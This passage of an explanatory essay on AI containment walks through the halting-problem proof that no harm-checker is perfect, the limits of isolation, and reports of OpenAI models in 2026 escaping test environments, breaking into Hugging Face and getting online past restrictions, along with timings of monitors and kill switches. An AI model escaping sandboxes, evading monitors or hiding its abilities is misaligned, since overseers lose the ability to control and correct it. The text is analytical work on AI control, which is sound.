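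Even a statement that looks correct can mean something unexpected. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) never gives a result below zero, so $3 - 5$ is 0. Someone who didn't know this could think a theorem about bank balances covered debts.

Most of this difficulty did not arise with the Unique Games Conjecture because mathematicians had spent years agreeing on its statement. The statement matters most, and it is far shorter than the proof, so experts can check it by eye. People have no agreed statement of what it would mean for an AI to act in their interests. If they asked the AI to write one, they would have to judge that statement themselves, which might be as hard as judging the AI's actions.

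Accepting a proof is also different from understanding it. A checker's approval shows that a theorem is true, but not why it is true or what to try next. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to simplify Claude's algorithm for 3SUM, and other people can learn from the simpler version. If AI produced important proofs faster than people could study them, mathematicians would know more and more facts that they couldn't explain. This might not matter for a finished program, just as passengers don't need to understand a jet engine. It matters more when people decide what to build next, because they would increasingly have to ask the AI.

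Most actions in the world can't be proven right in advance. An AI that recommends a treaty, a new manager or a site for a factory can give good reasons, but whether the advice is right depends on what other people will do over the next ten years. A debate might bring out the main considerations, but its judge couldn't see the outcome. By the time the results arrive, people may have followed thousands of other recommendations from the same system.

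Overseers could limit an AI to work they can check. *Control Inversion* allows that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers built formally verified systems with extreme care and expanded their abilities gradually. Aguirre thinks this would require the industry to reverse its current priorities almost completely. A company that took this route could sell proofs and verified software, but it would have to leave the market for AI managers, negotiators and advisers to its competitors.

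## Whether containment can be guaranteed

An overseer who can't check everything an AI does might prefer to check the AI itself, once, before switching it on. Ideally, a program would examine any other program and report whether running it would harm anybody. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no such tool can always be right. Their proof relies on an older theorem about the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

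### The halting problem

A program that counts to ten obviously stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, obviously doesn't. Other programs are much harder to judge. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy

$$x^n + y^n = z^n, \qquad n > 2$$

and stops if it finds any. Running it doesn't settle the matter, because after a billion years without a result it might still stop in the next second. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the search never ends.

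The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. To see why, suppose somebody has written a perfect checker called Halts. A program is a piece of text, so it can be the input to another program, or even to itself. Anyone who has Halts can then build a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and works as follows:

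1. It uses Halts to find out whether P would stop if P's input were its own text.
2. If Halts answers yes, Contrary loops forever.
3. If Halts answers no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop forever. Halts is wrong either way, so a perfect Halts can't exist. Correcting Halts for this one case wouldn't help, because anyone could build a new Contrary from the corrected version. Whether a program will stop is therefore undecidable, which means that no program can answer this yes-or-no question correctly for every input.

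### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker could be used as a perfect Halts. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody. Then write a program called HaltHarm that does two things:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It does something definitely harmful, such as opening the floodgates of a dam above a town.

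The computer reaches the second step only if T stops, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{yes} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

If T searches for an exception to Fermat's Last Theorem, the checker has to determine whether the theorem is true before it can report whether the town is safe. No checker can give the right answer for every T and I, because it would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

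The paper defines containment strictly. A machine is containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker, so the paper concludes that no program can carry it out in general. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Society's press statement *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that this difficulty makes a containment algorithm "unusable". In 2016, the abstract called "such containment" impossible in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues changed this to the slightly more cautious "total containment" in the journal version.

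### Recognising a superintelligence

The same construction works if the second step starts up a superintelligence instead of opening the floodgates. A test that could always tell whether a program was superintelligent could then be used to determine whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues take the general result from Rice's theorem of 1953, which establishes that no program can always detect a property of what programs compute if some programs have that property and others lack it. They conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived."

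Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that this stretches Rice's theorem too far. The theorem is about which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It doesn't cover how the program produces them, including its speed and memory use. Some traits of that kind are easy to check. For example, you can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

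Whether intelligence is undecidable therefore depends on its definition. Legg and Hutter judge a program only by its results, so Rice's theorem applies to their definition. If the definition includes the efficient use of time and memory, the theorem doesn't settle the question. Fox shows only that this proof doesn't rule out a general test in that case, not that such a test exists.

People can also recognise a superintelligence by its work, as they recognise a great chess player by watching her games. If a machine solves one problem after another that no expert could solve, that is good evidence that it is superintelligent, even if no test works on all programs. It is harder to establish that a machine is not superintelligent, since a machine that fails a test may be hiding its abilities.

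### How much the theorem covers

The proof about HaltHarm doesn't depend on a program being intelligent. It covers all programs at once, including calculators, spreadsheets and games. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, and point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People still use their phones, and it is reasonable to do so. The theorem alone is therefore no reason to think that a superintelligence is harder to contain than a spreadsheet.

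They reply that this everyday confidence may not carry over to a superintelligence. That worry is fair, because an AI, unlike a spreadsheet, might look for ways around its restrictions. But it concerns what the AI would try to do and how good it would be at it, and the theorem covers neither.

To extend its argument from all programs to a single superintelligence, the paper assumes that the superintelligence can run any other program and has at least one harmful action available. But the ability to run any program doesn't make a harmful action available. A web browser, for example, runs whatever code a website sends it, and that code can carry out any calculation that fits in memory. If the browser gives the code no way to delete the user's files, the files are safe whatever the code calculates. Browsers do have flaws, such as those GLM 5.3 used to break into Firefox, but these are mistakes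 in particular programs, and programmers can fix them.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A computer with $n$ bits of memory and no new input can be in at most $2^n$ different states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. This makes the halting problem decidable in principle for every real computer, but it helps very little in practice, because a machine with only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

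### Proofs, refusals and locked rooms

Overseers only need to know about the particular machine they oversee, and they still have three ways to make it safe under the theorem, though all three have major drawbacks.

People could still prove that one particular program is safe. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. An example is the search for "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols before stopping, out of all programs with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify them. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the best known five-state program stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record holder was the champion among about 63 trillion possible five-state programs. It used many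 methods, each of which worked for some of the programs.

Proofs are laborious to find, and there are limits on what anyone can prove things about. The paper notes that engineers verify software for jobs such as train scheduling, where the program and its inputs are tightly restricted. It argues that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't work under such restrictions. AI systems that write computer-checked proofs should greatly reduce the labour. But a modern AI's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody knows how to turn "these numbers won't lead to harm" into a theorem.

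Overseers could also refuse to run any program that lacks a proof of safety. An automatic checker would look for a proof within a time limit and reject the program if it didn't find one. This avoids Rahwan's difficulty, since people never have to wait for an answer that may never come. The operating system Linux already runs certain small add-on programs only if a checker can establish that they will finish and will use only the memory they are allowed.

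A checker that always answers and never approves a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it rejected only a finite number, someone could give it a list of them as exceptions, and it would then be the perfect checker that can't exist. When the Linux kernel's checker rejects a program, programmers can usually rewrite it until it passes. But a company whose best AI was rejected might have to use a much weaker one while its competitors could still use their best.

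Finally, people could lock the machine in a room with no connection to anything outside. The theorem doesn't apply, because isolating the machine doesn't require distinguishing harmful programs from harmless ones. One step of the proof even relies on isolation to keep T from hurting anyone.

A perfectly isolated AI is useless, and each channel that makes it useful also gives it some influence. If people ask it ten yes-or-no questions, it can reply in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, and they could decide beforehand how to respond to each. A message of 125 characters takes 1,000 bits, which allows about $10^{301}$ different messages, too many for anyone to examine in advance. A design for a new drug would be far longer. According to the paper, Bostrom argues that even a minimal channel can't be completely safe.

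### What counts as harm

The theorem assumes an exact definition of harm. Harm is easy to identify in the floodgates example but harder in most other cases. A surgeon cuts people open to help them. A vaccine might save 10,000 lives and cause three deaths. If harm means leaving anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been, a program that helps one shop lower its prices harms the shop across the road. If it means directly causing an injury, a program that talks someone into opening the floodgates counts as harmless.

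Fox distinguishes three problems: deciding what people want from machines, stating it precisely enough for a machine, and making sure the machine does it. On the second, he quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's remark that "everything is vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise, and that the precise version is then far from what anyone meant. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed letting machines learn what people want from people's behavior instead. That would avoid having to write down a definition, but a proof would still need one.

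A proof about harm would also need a mathematical model of how the machine's outputs affect people, which depends on what those people do next. So in practice, engineers prove something narrower, such as that a program never sends data to an address outside an approved list. That guarantee is exact and may be well worth having, but a program that meets it could still give its owner disastrous advice.

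### Opposite conclusions from the same limits

People have used limits on computation to argue both that a superintelligence must be weak (the complexity argument) and that nobody could contain one. Walsh cites undecidable questions as a limit on machines, while Alfonseca and colleagues cite them as a limit on the people guarding the machines. The two conclusions could both be true, since a weak AI might still be impossible to contain perfectly. But anyone reassured by the theorems in the first argument and alarmed by them in the second should check what they prove.

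These results show that no single method works in every case. An AI could gain a great deal of power without deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, just as people and companies do. Its guards only have to judge the program they are guarding, not every possible program. Someone would need evidence about the tasks that bring power to show that an AI would be weak, and evidence about that AI and the barriers around it to show that it would escape. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, also argues that the theorem doesn't rule out practical work on making AI safe.

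The limits also apply equally to the guards and the superintelligence. Fox argues that any machine that obeys the laws of physics, however intelligent, can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute given enough time and memory. Replacing human guards with a cleverer AI would therefore not make it possible to check perfectly for harm. A superintelligence would likewise have no general method for telling which of its possible successors would share its goals.

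### How OpenAI contains its models

AI companies don't have a proof that their models are safe, so they rely on barriers, alarms and the ability to stop a model quickly. OpenAI's barriers failed repeatedly in 2026. California has sued the company over at least 80 escapes by its agents from testing environments (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). In July, several OpenAI models got around their controls during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was in training and wasn't supposed to have live internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

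According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect a successful attempt, and it did.

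OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its methods. According to EconoTimes, the company now trains these models without live internet access, monitors everything they do during research, and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a model gets online, security staff receive an alert and the model's work pauses automatically. The company doesn't claim that these measures would stop every escape.

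A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI doesn't yet think it can rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. It therefore uses several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. If two barriers each stop 99% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But the same report notes that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. If each of them made one such attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed is

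$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

The odds are worse if a trick that defeats one barrier also tends to defeat the other.

Stopping a model has become much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if the system itself breaks down, on the same principle as a checker that rejects whatever it can't verify. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to notice a problem. If the alert and the response took as long as they did in September, the total would be nearly 16 minutes. In that time, an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed could do 2.6 to 26 hours of human work. Automatic pausing should remove the wait for a person if it works better than it did in September.

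Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. After a public release, a model may run in data centres around the world, including some its developer doesn't control. Stan reports that experts therefore doubt whether the kill switches some American lawmakers want to require would be enough.

These precautions cost money and can delay releases. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet safety standards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

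The strictest isolation also ends before a model's public release. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's employees use it for real work, where it has access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, automatic safeguards and monitoring from then on.
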